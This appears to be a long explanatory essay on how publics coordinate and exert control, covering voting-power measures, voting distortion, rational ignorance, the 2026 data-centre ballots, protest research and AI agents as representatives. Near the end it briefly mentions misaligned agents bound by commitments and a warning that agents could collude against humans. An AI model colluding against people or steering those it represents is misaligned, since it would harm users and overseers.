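Joint capacity is 1 bit in every row because five people who coordinate can pass or block the proposal under any of these rules. The rules differ in how much agreement they require. Requiring more agreement gives each member a stronger veto but makes it harder for the group, and for that member, to get anything done.

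In 1943, during the negotiations that led to the International Monetary Fund, the Americans wanted major decisions to require four-fifths of the votes. They then had 33%, so they could block any decision they disliked. John Maynard Keynes replied that the rule would limit their power to make changes as much as it increased their power to stop them. The Americans got their way. Leech calculates that at the 85% threshold the Fund later used for special decisions, the United States can block any proposal, but neither it nor any other large member has much power to get one passed.

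Rules can also make action too easy. In one of Coleman's examples, any farmer beside a stream can decide alone to pollute it, but cleaning it up would probably take a majority decision.

### The Council of the European Union

Governments of the member states vote on EU laws in the Council, mostly by a qualified majority. Hosli, Plechanovová and Kaniovski (2018), in *Vote Probabilities, Thresholds and Actor Preferences*, calculated Coleman's measure for successive treaties, and then repeated the calculation for states that vote yes more often than not:

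| Rules | Members | Power to act | Chance of passing if each state votes yes 60% of the time | Chance of passing if each votes yes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Nice | 15 | 7.8% | 23% | 97% |
| Nice | 25 | 3.6% | 16% | 98% |
| Nice | 28 | 1.9% | 11% | 98% |
| Lisbon | 28 | 11.3% | 37% | 99% |

The 11.3% comes from *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council* (2015). Hosli and colleagues give 13.9%, but they let a proposal pass with 15 supporting states, while the treaty's 55% threshold requires 16 of 28. Their 37% is probably a little too high for the same reason.

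The fall under the Nice rules is mostly due to the larger membership. Felsenthal and Machover (2001), in *The Treaty of Nice and Qualified Majority Voting*, explain that with a fixed percentage threshold above one half, action gets harder as members join. When people vote at random, the share of yes votes in a large group is nearly always close to 50%. In a group of 10, 17% of vote patterns meet a 70% threshold, but in a group of 100, only about 1 in 25,000 do.

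The Lisbon rules lowered the threshold to 55% of the states representing 65% of the population. With today's 27 members, the power to act is 13.2%, according to Petróczy and Csató (2023), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*. They also examined a Franco-German proposal to set both thresholds at 60%. This would relax the population rule but substantially reduce the Council's power to act, because a measure would need the support of 17 states instead of 15.

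These percentages are a poor forecast of what the Council does. Before 2004, member states supported proposals in formal votes almost 98% of the time, and at rates like that the differences between the treaties nearly disappear. Member states' votes are also strongly correlated. Petróczy and Csató describe a standard way to model this, in which a probability is drawn at random for each proposal and every member votes yes with that probability. All 27 members would then approve a proposal 1 time in 28, compared with 1 time in 134 million if each member tossed a separate coin.

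Leech defends the random votes as a way to study the rule itself, without any claim about behaviour. Felsenthal and Machover add that a 7.8% power to act did not mean that 12 out of 13 proposals failed, because the European Commission normally makes sure of support before it proposes anything. They treat the number as a sign of how much diplomacy a proposal needs to pass. On this reading, a demanding rule makes coordination harder before the vote, and Hosli and colleagues expect enlargement to do the same by lengthening the bargaining. Neither effect appears in the voting records. The measure therefore works best for comparing rules and is of little use for judging how much a particular group can achieve.

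### What a short ballot can miss

Coleman measures how easily a group can act, whether or not the action is good. Computer scientists use *distortion* to measure how bad the result of a vote can be. Suppose each voter divides one point of value among the options according to how much she would like each to win. Distortion is the highest possible ratio of the best option's total value to the winner's. A distortion of 1 means that the best option always wins.

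Imagine 800 people who each vote for one of eight candidates. Every candidate gets about 100 votes, and A wins by one or two.

- A's 100 supporters hardly care who wins, and value all eight candidates equally.
- B's 100 supporters want B and nobody else.
- The other 600 people split their point almost evenly between their own favourite and B.

Candidate A is worth 12.5 points in total, the least of all eight candidates, while candidate B is worth about 412.5, or 33 times as much. All eight receive nearly the same number of votes, so nobody could detect this difference by counting the ballots.

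With m options, the worst case for this kind of ballot grows in proportion to m². Full rankings would have prevented the bad result for the 800 voters, because 700 of them put B first or second, but rankings do not always prevent such results. Even the best rule that picks a winner from rankings without using chance has a distortion of order m², because a ranking does not show how strongly a voter feels. Ebadian and Shah show in *Every Bit Helps* that asking each voter two questions about how much she values particular options, in addition to her ranking, reduces distortion to the order of √m.

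Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, worked out in 2020 how many bits each voter must send to keep distortion down to d. If everyone answers the same question, fixed in advance, it takes about

m / d bits

and if everyone answers the same question, drawn at random, it takes about

m / d³ bits

Both formulas leave out logarithmic factors. Halving the distortion takes about twice as many bits with a fixed question and eight times as many with a random one. But at a distortion of 10, a random question takes only about a hundredth as many bits as a fixed one.

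Voters can send even less information if they do not all answer in the same way. The same paper cites earlier work in which each voter sends only the number of bits needed to name a favourite, yet distortion stays below a fixed limit however many options there are. Suppose each of the 800 people picks a candidate at random, with probabilities equal to the values she places on them. A then gets about 12 votes and B about 412, so the best candidate wins instead of the worst, still with 3 bits per person. Few people would vote like this, because they would sometimes have to vote against their favourite to make the count accurate.

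Real voters may show how strongly they feel by accident. Someone who barely prefers one option will sometimes choose another, while someone who strongly prefers it almost never will, so vote shares in a large electorate reflect the strength of people's preferences. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) models ballots with this kind of noise, where each option is worth between 0 and 1 to each voter. At one noise level, a voter ranks an option worth 1 above an option worth 0 more than 99% of the time, but ranks the better of two options first only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.1. At that level, two well-known rules that use whole rankings have a distortion of at most about 5, however many options there are. If people name only their favourite among 100 options, the worst-case distortion is at least about 49.

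Several short rounds can also replace one long ballot. In a common model of politics, voters and candidates are points on a map and each voter wants a winner close to her. No rule that uses only rankings, without chance, can guarantee a distortion below 3. Chen, Cheng and Wang (2026), in *Tree Plurality Veto*, designed a procedure that comes close with far less communication. With 100 candidates and three rounds, it works like this:

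1. Everyone names a favourite, and people with the same favourite form a group.
2. The groups combine ten at a time, and the people in each combined group rank its ten favourites to choose one.
3. Everyone ranks the ten remaining candidates.

Each voter sends about 50 bits instead of the 525 in a full ranking, and distortion is at most 5. A primary followed by a general election works roughly this way. But voters must go to the polls three times, and Salahshour and colleagues found in their experiment that people drop out when each vote has a cost.

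All of this concerns the worst case, and an ordinary election with two or three serious candidates will usually do better. The larger weakness of these models is that every voter in them already knows, at least roughly, what each option is worth to her.

### Why voters may not look

Learning which candidate is better takes time, and the economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that most people have little reason to spend it, an idea now known as rational ignorance. Take an electorate of 20 million in which one vote has about a 1 in 2.5 million chance of deciding the result. If the better candidate is worth $1,000 to every voter, an evening of reading that turns a wrong vote into a right one is worth 0.04 cents to the reader and $8,000 to the whole electorate. Political knowledge is therefore a public good, and people free-ride on one another's attention just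 as the members of Olson's groups free-ride on one another's effort.

An election can still pick the better candidate when most voters are uninformed. Suppose only 1% of the 20 million know which candidate is better and the rest vote at random. The random votes typically produce a margin of about 4,500 for one candidate or the other, which the 200,000 informed voters easily outweigh. But this works only if the uninformed voters' mistakes cancel out. If 50.6% of them vote for the worse candidate, that candidate wins.

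Downs pointed out that people can also use shortcuts, such as party labels and news they come across through work or entertainment. He expected people to know more about policies that affect their earning than about those that affect their spending, since most people earn in one line of business and spend in many. That would favour producers over consumers, which Olson's account of lobbying also predicts, but for a different reason.

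*Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters* (Matějka and Tabellini, 2021) formally models how voters' limited attention affects the policies candidates offer. Two candidates each commit to a set of policies. Voters see these policies imprecisely, and seeing them more clearly takes effort, so each voter focuses on the policies where she has most at stake. The candidates know this and give most weight to the voters who are paying attention and the issues they follow.

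Suppose a subsidy would pay $500 to each of 1,000 growers and cost a million other people $1 each, for a net public loss of $500,000. If 60% of the growers notice a candidate's promise of the subsidy and only 10% of the others do, those who notice include growers who would gain $300,000 in total and others who would lose $100,000. The candidate therefore promises the subsidy despite the net loss, even though everyone has an equal vote and both candidates want only to win.

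In the full model, small groups and people with extreme preferences gain influence, divisive issues attract the most attention, and public goods get too little money. More detailed information makes these problems worse, because people can then follow the one item that concerns them and skip the rest. The model is theoretical, so it does not show how large these effects are in real elections. But it gives reason to doubt that uninformed voters' mistakes will cancel out, because people's attention depends on what they have at stake and is not random.

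### A few issues at a time

Governments also have limited attention, and the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argued in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that this shapes much of what they do. A legislature can follow many subjects at once through its committees, but its leaders and the full chamber can take up only a few. Most issues wait while problems build up, until one suddenly gets attention and a large response. US federal spending fits this pattern. Most parts of the budget hardly change in most years, but very large jumps are far more common than a bell curve would predict.

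Jones and Baumgartner compared what Americans told pollsters was the country's most important problem with what Congress was working on. The subjects of congressional hearings matched the public's concerns fairly well, but the laws Congress passed matched them less closely. This suggests that the public's priorities reach the legislature but many of them don't become law.

Limited attention makes the choice of questions very valuable. If a legislature has time for 10 of 100 possible issues in a year, it can choose them in about 17 trillion ways, so the choice carries about 44 bits. Yes-or-no votes on those ten issues carry only 10 bits. Whoever sets the agenda may therefore have more than four times the capacity of the people who vote on it. An electorate that can only answer questions chosen by others lacks most of the control it could have.

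### The data-centre votes

Citizens can sometimes put the question themselves. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the large computing sites that run AI and other internet services. They went against development in 40 of them, as Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*:

| What voters did | Measures |
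|---|---|
| Approved full or partial bans | 17 |
| Approved moratoriums, zoning rules or other binding conditions | 8 |
| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected rezoning or other steps that would have helped development | 6 |
| Rejected non-binding statements of support | 7 |
| Sided with development | 1 |

Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, were the exception, rejecting a review requirement for certain developments. Voters had also favoured limits on all six local measures earlier in the year.

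Pareto and Olson would have expected the developers to win, because a few developers had a great deal to gain, while thousands of residents each had a smaller stake in their bills, water and surroundings. But once the question was on the ballot, a resident could take part with a few minutes and one bit of information, a yes or no, and her vote counted as much as anyone's. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so small groups of organisers did the harder work of getting those measures on the ballot for everyone else. These groups are close to what Oliver and Marwell meant by a critical mass.

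People were also already paying attention to the issue. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that when he asked people about their problems, they almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Voters would have been much less prepared for a ballot on an obscure point of water law.

Winning nearly every measure probably overstates how often a public would succeed, because people are more likely to start a petition where they expect to win. Still, opposition went well beyond the towns that voted. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, 71% of people favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, according to an October poll cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). A yes-or-no vote was enough here because opinion was lopsided and each town could act by itself. This is good evidence that simple institutions can recover much of the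 control a dispersed public loses.

A yes-or-no vote is less useful for setting terms. A resident who would accept a data centre if its owner paid for new power lines cannot say so by voting on a ban. Some towns have found ways round this. Bonatesta reports that Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of power or use more than half a million gallons of water a day. Residents will be able to judge each large project on its merits, provided their attention lasts.

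The towns also decided separately. A developer that one town rejects can apply to the next, and forty refusals may do little to change how many data centres the country builds or who pays for their electricity. Those questions fall to state and national governments, where data centres compete with other issues for a place on the agenda.

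## Has cheaper communication given publics more control?

There is good evidence that cheaper communication brings more people into the streets, but much weaker evidence that it gives them more control. In 1990, telling ten thousand strangers where to meet took a printing press or a radio station. By 2010, anyone with a phone and a large enough online following could do it for almost nothing. If difficulty communicating is the main thing that holds publics back, people should now act together more often and get what they want more often when they do. However, the success rate of mass protest movements has fallen.

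### Phones and protest in Africa

It is hard to show that phones or social networks cause protest. *Facebook Causes Protests* (2021) names two obstacles. Places with good internet access tend to differ from other places in wealth and education, which independently affect politics, and political unrest may lead people to join a network. Researchers therefore look for something that affects who gets connected but has no other link to protest.

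*Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) estimated how mobile coverage affected protest in Africa by comparing small areas within the same country from 1998 to 2012, when basic phones for calls and texts were spreading across the continent. The estimate relied on differences in lightning, because strikes damage phone equipment and coverage spread more slowly where lightning was common. When a country's economic growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8% to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none, depending on the measure of protest. In good times, coverage made no difference. Lightning had no relationship with protest before phones arrived, which supports the claim that lightning affected protest only through phones.

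*Liberation Technology*, the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, attributes about half of phone coverage's effect on protest to people learning more and half to people coordinating better. Coverage mattered most in cities, in undemocratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media. But phones increased protest only when people already had a grievance and little work to lose by protesting, so cheaper communication seems to add to an existing incentive rather than replace the need for one.

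### A social network in Russia

*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studies VK, Russia's most popular social network. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. Its first users were mostly fellow students, and their friends and relatives at home joined next. Cities that happened to send more students to the university while Durov studied there therefore had more VK users in 2011, while cities that sent more students a few years earlier or later did not.

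In December 2011, fraud in a parliamentary election set off protests across Russia. Enikolopov and colleagues compared 625 cities, leaving out Moscow and Saint Petersburg. They estimated that 10% more users of the social network VK in a city raised the chance of a protest there by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. The increase in the chance of a protest is large, since only about 13% of the cities had one.

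The researchers later discovered that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 cities. Their original calculation adjusted for each city's distance from both Moscow and Saint Petersburg, but the correct distances were so similar that the calculation no longer worked. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), in *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*, used driving distances instead and estimated an effect of about 4 percentage points on the chance of a protest and about 18% on the number of protesters. Dropping one of the two distances gave similar results. But the first effect could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 11 points, and the second from about 1% to 62%.

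VK seems to have increased protest by helping people coordinate, not by turning them against the government. Cities with more VK users gave the ruling party a somewhat larger share of the vote in 2011, although the corrected estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. VK increased protest more in larger cities, where organising is harder. Among larger cities, those whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protesters. Users of either network could find news of the fraud, but they could plan together only on a network they shared.

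These were the largest political protests in Russia since the collapse of the Soviet Union, but they achieved nothing tangible. After a rally in May 2012 ended in clashes with police, the authorities charged more than 30 activists and the movement declined. The authorities soon began centralised censorship of social media, largely in response to the protests, and by 2014 Durov had lost control of VK. The platform clearly increased collective activity, but the public may have ended up with less usable control than before, because it lost some of its freedom to coordinate.

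### The record of mass campaigns

For their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled data on 323 mass campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They included only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants and major aims, such as overthrowing a government or winning independence. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak.

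Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019. Among those that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones had succeeded. But nonviolent campaigns have done worse recently, and on average they have become smaller:

| Decade | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Average share of the population taking part at the peak |
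|---|---|---|
| 1980s | Above 40% | 2.0% |
| 1990s | 65% | 2.7% |
| 2000s | Above 40% | Lower than in the 1990s |
| 2010s | Under 34% | 1.3% |

Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) still puts the success rate since 2010 below 34%. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, which Chenoweth directs, reports that about 90% of movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. That figure covers a different set of movements and is given without an explanation of how it was calculated, so it does not show that the success rate has fallen further.

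The success rate can fall without the number of successes falling. People began 96 nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, compared with 60 in the 2000s. If a third of the 96 succeed, that is 32 successes, while a success rate of 40% to 65% in the 2000s would have meant 24 to 39. Cheaper communication may have allowed people to start more campaigns that had little chance of success, which would lower the rate without reducing anyone's control. Chenoweth considered this kind of statistical explanation and doubted it, because armed campaigns have also become less successful even as they have become rarer.

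The timing of the decline makes it hard to blame on social media. *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, which introduced a later version of the data, dates the decline from 2001, several years before Facebook or Twitter existed.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. The rules for classifying campaigns exclude the American civil rights movement, which did not try to overthrow the government, and treat India's independence struggle as only a partial success because it took too long. In *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, Race Maksimovic and Raqib (2026) argue that judging a movement by whether it removes a leader in a single attempt hides gains. That test can also exaggerate success. Sudan's movement removed Omar al-Bashir in 2019, but the army seized full power in 2021. A public that removes a ruler still has little control if it cannot influence who comes next.

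*How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) re-examines the original analysis and finds that Chenoweth and Stephan misreported some results, and that reasonable changes to the statistical models could remove the advantage of nonviolence. These findings are a serious problem for the claim that peaceful campaigns work much better than violent ones. They matter less for the recent decline, which is visible in simple counts of successes and failures, although those counts depend on how researchers classify each campaign.

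### The 3.5% rule

Many activists know Chenoweth's work through the 3.5% figure. In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth reported that governments had almost always given way when a campaign brought that share of the population into a single peak event. In the United States that would be nearly 12 million people. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, Chenoweth's team estimates that between 2 and 4.8 million people, or roughly 0.6% to 1.4% of the population, joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump on 14 June 2025.

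The 3.5% rule has at least two exceptions. Harvard Magazine notes that movements in Bahrain and Brunei passed that threshold and failed. Small movements can also win if they persuade the right people, such as business leaders, to abandon the government. Chenoweth calls the figure a rule of thumb and considers organisation and leadership about as important as numbers.

A movement may reach 3.5% of the population partly because the government is already weak, since people with high thresholds for joining wait until the movement looks likely to win. Reaching 3.5% therefore may not cause a government to fall. An organiser who used social media to reach 3.5% against a strong government might get a very different result from those in the historical data.

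### Crowds without organisations

In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci offered an explanation for why large protests now achieve less. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging transport, food and loudspeakers, and settling disputes between the groups involved. That work also built an organisation that could make decisions, negotiate and change tactics. A movement that uses social media to fill a square within days skips this work, so it never builds such an organisation.

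Tufekci used the term *tactical freeze* for when a movement can repeat its first tactic but cannot agree on another. During the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Istanbul, for example, the government offered talks, but the protesters had no accepted way to choose representatives or decide whether to take a deal.

This fits the difference between matching and deciding. A single post can tell everyone to meet in the same square at noon. But thousands of people have to compare opinions to decide what to accept from a government, and those who lose the argument have to go along with the result. Easier messaging helps much less with deciding, because people have no more time to read messages than they did before.

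When mobilising is easier, a government can learn less from a large crowd about how well organised a movement is. Suppose half of all movements are well organised, and that 80% of those can fill a square but only 10% of the others can. A full square then means an 89% chance that the movement is well organised. If social media raises the two figures to 95% and 60%, that chance drops to 61%. Seeing whether the square is full now gives the government an average of 0.14 bits of information about whether the movement is well organised, down from 0.40, so it may reasonably ignore a crowd that would once have worried it.

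Chenoweth largely agrees with Tufekci. Chenoweth argues that recent movements have relied too much on street demonstrations and neglected strikes and other forms of non-cooperation, which take more planning but disrupt a government more. Recent campaigns have also been smaller at their peak, on average, which fits Tufekci's argument less well because it implies large crowds with little organization behind them. The argument and the decline in size could be consistent if social media mainly helps people start many small campaigns.

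A 2011 boycott of cottage cheese in Israel, organised on Facebook after a steep price rise, fits the argument better. According to a study cited by Enikolopov and colleagues, prices fell at once and stayed low for years. The boycotters had one simple demand, each person could take part by not buying the cheese, and nobody had to negotiate. Cheaper communication can bring a public real control when its members only need to take the same action.

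### Better-prepared governments

The main rival explanation is that governments have learned how to defeat protests. Chenoweth suggested this in a 2017 article (summarised in Waging Nonviolence, 2017), but by 2020 thought that changes in the movements were a better explanation. Well-organised campaigns had still brought down many governments that had looked immovable, such as Bashir's in Sudan.

More recently, Chenoweth has put more weight on how governments have adapted. In Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on the crowd, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in it. Governments now train their forces to resist such feelings, purge officers whose loyalty is in doubt, or bring in outsiders, as Bahrain did with Saudi troops. Chenoweth considers the resulting fall in defections more significant than movements' reliance on street protest.

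Armed campaigns support this view. Their success rate has been falling since the 1970s, and only 8% have succeeded since 2010. Armed groups do not depend on crowds that gather through social media, so Tufekci's argument cannot explain this decline. Stronger governments could explain both declines, although armed groups also lost foreign sponsors when the Cold War ended.

A fair test would compare movements that faced similar governments, some with established organisations behind them and some without. Sudan's professional associations played an important part in 2019, but one case is not enough evidence. Chenoweth still describes the decline as puzzling. The explanations may also reinforce each other, because a prepared government can more easily wait out a movement that cannot change tactics, and the police can use a public call to protest to learn where to go.

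### What Chinese censors removed

Chinese censorship gives some idea of which kinds of communication a government fears. For a 2013 study, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011, before censors could reach them. When they checked the posts again later, about 13% had disappeared.

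Censors often allowed harsh criticism of officials and policies, but removed posts about events that might bring people together offline, even when the posts supported the government. One target was a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation, which had sent crowds to the shops after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan. In a follow-up experiment published in 2014, the researchers wrote their own posts on 100 sites and found much the same pattern.

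Adding up each user's freedom to complain would have given a high total, but users had trouble finding out whether and when others would act with them. The censors mostly targeted this common knowledge, which people need to turn separate complaints into a joint plan. Without it, a million people can express anger publicly and still be unable to act together. Their complaints may even help the government identify local officials who are causing trouble.

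Later studies complicate this account. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu reported in 2017 that millions of posts about protests stayed up on Sina Weibo, a Chinese network similar to Twitter, between 2009 and 2013. The posts helped to predict protests, so officials may have found them useful for surveillance. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that much of the criticism King and colleagues found uncensored was about policies on which the government had asked for comments, so it was weaker evidence of tolerance than it seemed. King and colleagues' findings also describe 2011, and the government has since tightened its control over critical speech.

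Governments can also interfere without deleting anything. In 2017, King, Pan and Roberts estimated that the Chinese government was fabricating about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly to distract people rather than argue with them. Cheap communication also makes this possible, because a government that can send messages for free can send enough of them to use up the public's attention.

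### Why control is harder to study than protest

Researchers could use lightning and the home cities of Durov's classmates to study protest because protests can differ between areas or cities, but a national government's decision applies to the whole country. If the Russian government refuses to hold a new election, its refusal applies to all 625 cities, so comparing them cannot show whether VK gave Russians more influence over that decision. Researchers have to compare whole countries or decades instead, and many things besides the price of a message change from one decade to the next.

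Elections offer partial evidence because they produce measurable results in many places. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found in 2021 that mobile internet had reduced people's confidence in their governments and made incumbents less likely to win re-election, according to Microeconomic Insights. Cheaper communication therefore seems to affect who governs, but this finding offers no evidence on whether voters then get more of what they want from the winners.

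The success rate of mass campaigns has fallen even though sending messages now costs almost nothing. If that cost had been the main barrier everywhere, successful campaigns should have clearly increased, and they have not. Phones and social networks may still help these campaigns. Governments have had access to the same technology, and protesters might have done even worse without it.

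## Will AI agents narrow the gap or widen it?

Phones and social networks made it easy to send a message, but people still had to read it, decide what they thought and agree on a plan. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person with little supervision, could take over much of that work. If limited attention holds the public back, agents should help where phones did not. But agents could also steer the people they speak for, or do so much of the world's work that institutions no longer need the public's cooperation.

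### How agents might bargain

A detailed proposal for how agents could help comes from Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's point that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap. Bargaining is usually expensive, because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce the result. In one of Krier's examples, agents do all of this for a delivery truck and the residents of a street:

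1. A resident's agent knows that her child has asthma and that she strongly prefers to keep diesel fumes away.
2. It announces a price for driving down the street, and the neighbours' agents do the same.
3. The truck's agent compares the total with the cost of a detour, then either pays or goes another way.
4. An automated escrow account handles the payment, and a court can enforce the deal if the company refuses to pay.

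The same method could serve a large group. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price. Krier believes this would solve the collective action problem, but whether it does depends on who holds the rights at the start. If residents have a right to clean air, the factory must pay them, which gives each of them a reason to join. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents must pay it to stop. Each resident would then get cleaner air whether or not she had paid, so an agent perfectly loyal to its user might advise her to let her neighbours pay.

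When residents do have the rights, they can hold out for more money. To address this, Krier proposes a bargaining club in which homeowners privately enter the lowest payment they would take to allow a new building nearby. Software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer and pays everyone the same price, so homeowners gain nothing by exaggerating.

This works less well if every homeowner has a veto. Suppose 99 owners would accept $10,000 each, one wants $50,000, and the developer stands to gain $2 million. The minimums add up to $1.04 million, so a deal could benefit everyone. But paying every owner $50,000 would cost $5 million, so the developer walks away. The developer could afford to pay each owner her own minimum, but then every owner would have a reason to exaggerate it. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that, in a broad class of problems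 like this, the chance of a voluntary agreement falls towards zero as the group grows. Their result holds even if communication takes no time or effort, so faster agents would not change it.

Krier also suggests weakening the veto by charging owners a recurring fee based on the price they claim. At 1% a year, someone who demanded $10 million would owe $100,000 each year. The fee would discourage owners from exaggerating their price, but few would volunteer to pay it, so a government would probably have to impose it. Krier accepts that agents need a state to define rights and enforce contracts, and that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it. He also wants communities to settle some questions by equal votes instead of by what people can pay.

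### When everyone has an agent

The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to make bargaining much easier. They think agents could carry out some procedures that are too demanding for people today. For example, a well-known method for matching workers to jobs requires everyone to rank all the options. Few people could rank thousands of jobs, but an agent might do it from a conversation about what its user wants. Agents could similarly let a public express far more than a ballot allows.

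How well this works will depend on how complicated people's preferences are. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale. A buyer may care about dozens of things, including some she has never put into words, and most public questions involve preferences more like hers.

Agents can also do harm when everyone uses them. AI already lets people send out large numbers of customised job applications. Each applicant gains by sending more, but the combined volume makes it harder for employers to find the right candidate. Something similar could happen in politics. Today, a legislator who receives 10,000 carefully written letters learns that 10,000 people cared enough to write. If agents write the letters, she learns much less, just as a government now learns less from a large protest than it once did.

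Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for each message or requiring proof that a unique human is behind it. Such proof would also stop one person from posing as a movement. But these measures restore some of the costs that agents removed, and a fee is a bigger obstacle for poor people than for rich ones.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) sets out a plan to build the security tools that agents would need to deal with strangers. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, is putting nearly £50 million into the programme. Its aims include letting agents make binding commitments that others can verify and letting them prove they have deleted confidential information. Teams will compete in an arena where agents run small businesses, and separate challenges will score agents on how well they complete tasks without breaking their users' security rules.

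Verifiable commitments could help a group act together without anyone having to trust a stranger's word. In Granovetter's stalled crowd, for instance, agents could find the two people whose agreement would set off everyone else, and commit both of them to act.

ARIA treats coordination as separate from alignment, the problem of making an agent follow its user's wishes, and believes it can make progress on coordination even with misaligned agents. That is reasonable for research on secure communication, but in actual use a binding commitment makes a misaligned agent more dangerous, because its user cannot easily get out of a deal she never wanted. ARIA itself warns that agents with cryptographic skills might collude against humans.

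### Tests with people

Researchers have begun to test agents as representatives. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. Each person tried three processes in random order, with a different topic each time:

| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
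|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents that played other people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview to an agent, which then debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI system, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

People preferred to speak for themselves but rated an agent's debate as about equally fair. Having an agent closed a little over half of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion on this scale, and 68% on a longer questionnaire. But nobody in the study debated with other humans. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare agents with a discussion among people.

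The study measured satisfaction, and Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their simple task makes it hard to detect changes in what groups decide. Their simulations are more informative about control. In 5,947 debates between agents representing invented people, an agent pulled the budget closer to its user's wishes if the user told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers. Speaking later also helped. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. People who know how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better one, may therefore get more than an equal say.

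*Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) studies a public website of the same name, where an agent interviews its user, then joins debates on its own and ranks possible joint statements. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing users on the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with more information about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own assumptions were replacing the users' views, although they had only 33 opinions from topic interviews to compare.

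Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions. But an agent that joins hundreds of debates produces hundreds of opinions to check, so delegation saves attention only if people can safely leave most of those opinions unread.

AI can also help people deliberate without replacing them. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, a forum post broadly sympathetic to Krier, argues that he focuses too much on personal agents when many other tools are possible. One is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts a group statement from people's opinions and revises it after they respond. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), it found common ground better than human mediators did, and groups were less divided afterwards.

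Experiments with live discussion gave less encouraging results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide real donations among charities, with five minutes to talk in each round. In the larger of the two studies, with 675 people, every group had one round without a facilitator and one with each of two kinds of AI facilitator. The AI did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups agreed closely anyway. Participants still preferred having it, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although speaking turns were no more equal.

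The AI facilitators also changed where the money went. The share for one women's charity fell by 5.5 percentage points with one facilitator and 3.8 with the other. Parisi and colleagues think this happened partly because the AI repeated unusual proposals in its summaries and so gave them more weight. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result is confirmed, a facilitator can change what people agree to even when it doesn't change their level of agreement.

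People can feel better about a decision without having any more control over it. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 181 participants an interactive map of other people's views and experiences, compiled from AI interviews. The map raised trust in the decisions by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect, even though the researchers had arranged for every decision to go against the participant and nobody had any control over the outcome. Such trust is valuable in a democracy, where somebody always loses, but surveys of trust or satisfaction cannot show whether agents give people more power.

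### The power to withhold

The pessimistic case is that AI could leave people with less power even if they coordinated perfectly. Much of the public's power comes from its ability to refuse to work, pay taxes or fight. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's labour, taxes and military service. If AI can supply the labour and generate the revenue, refusing will put much less pressure on those in power.

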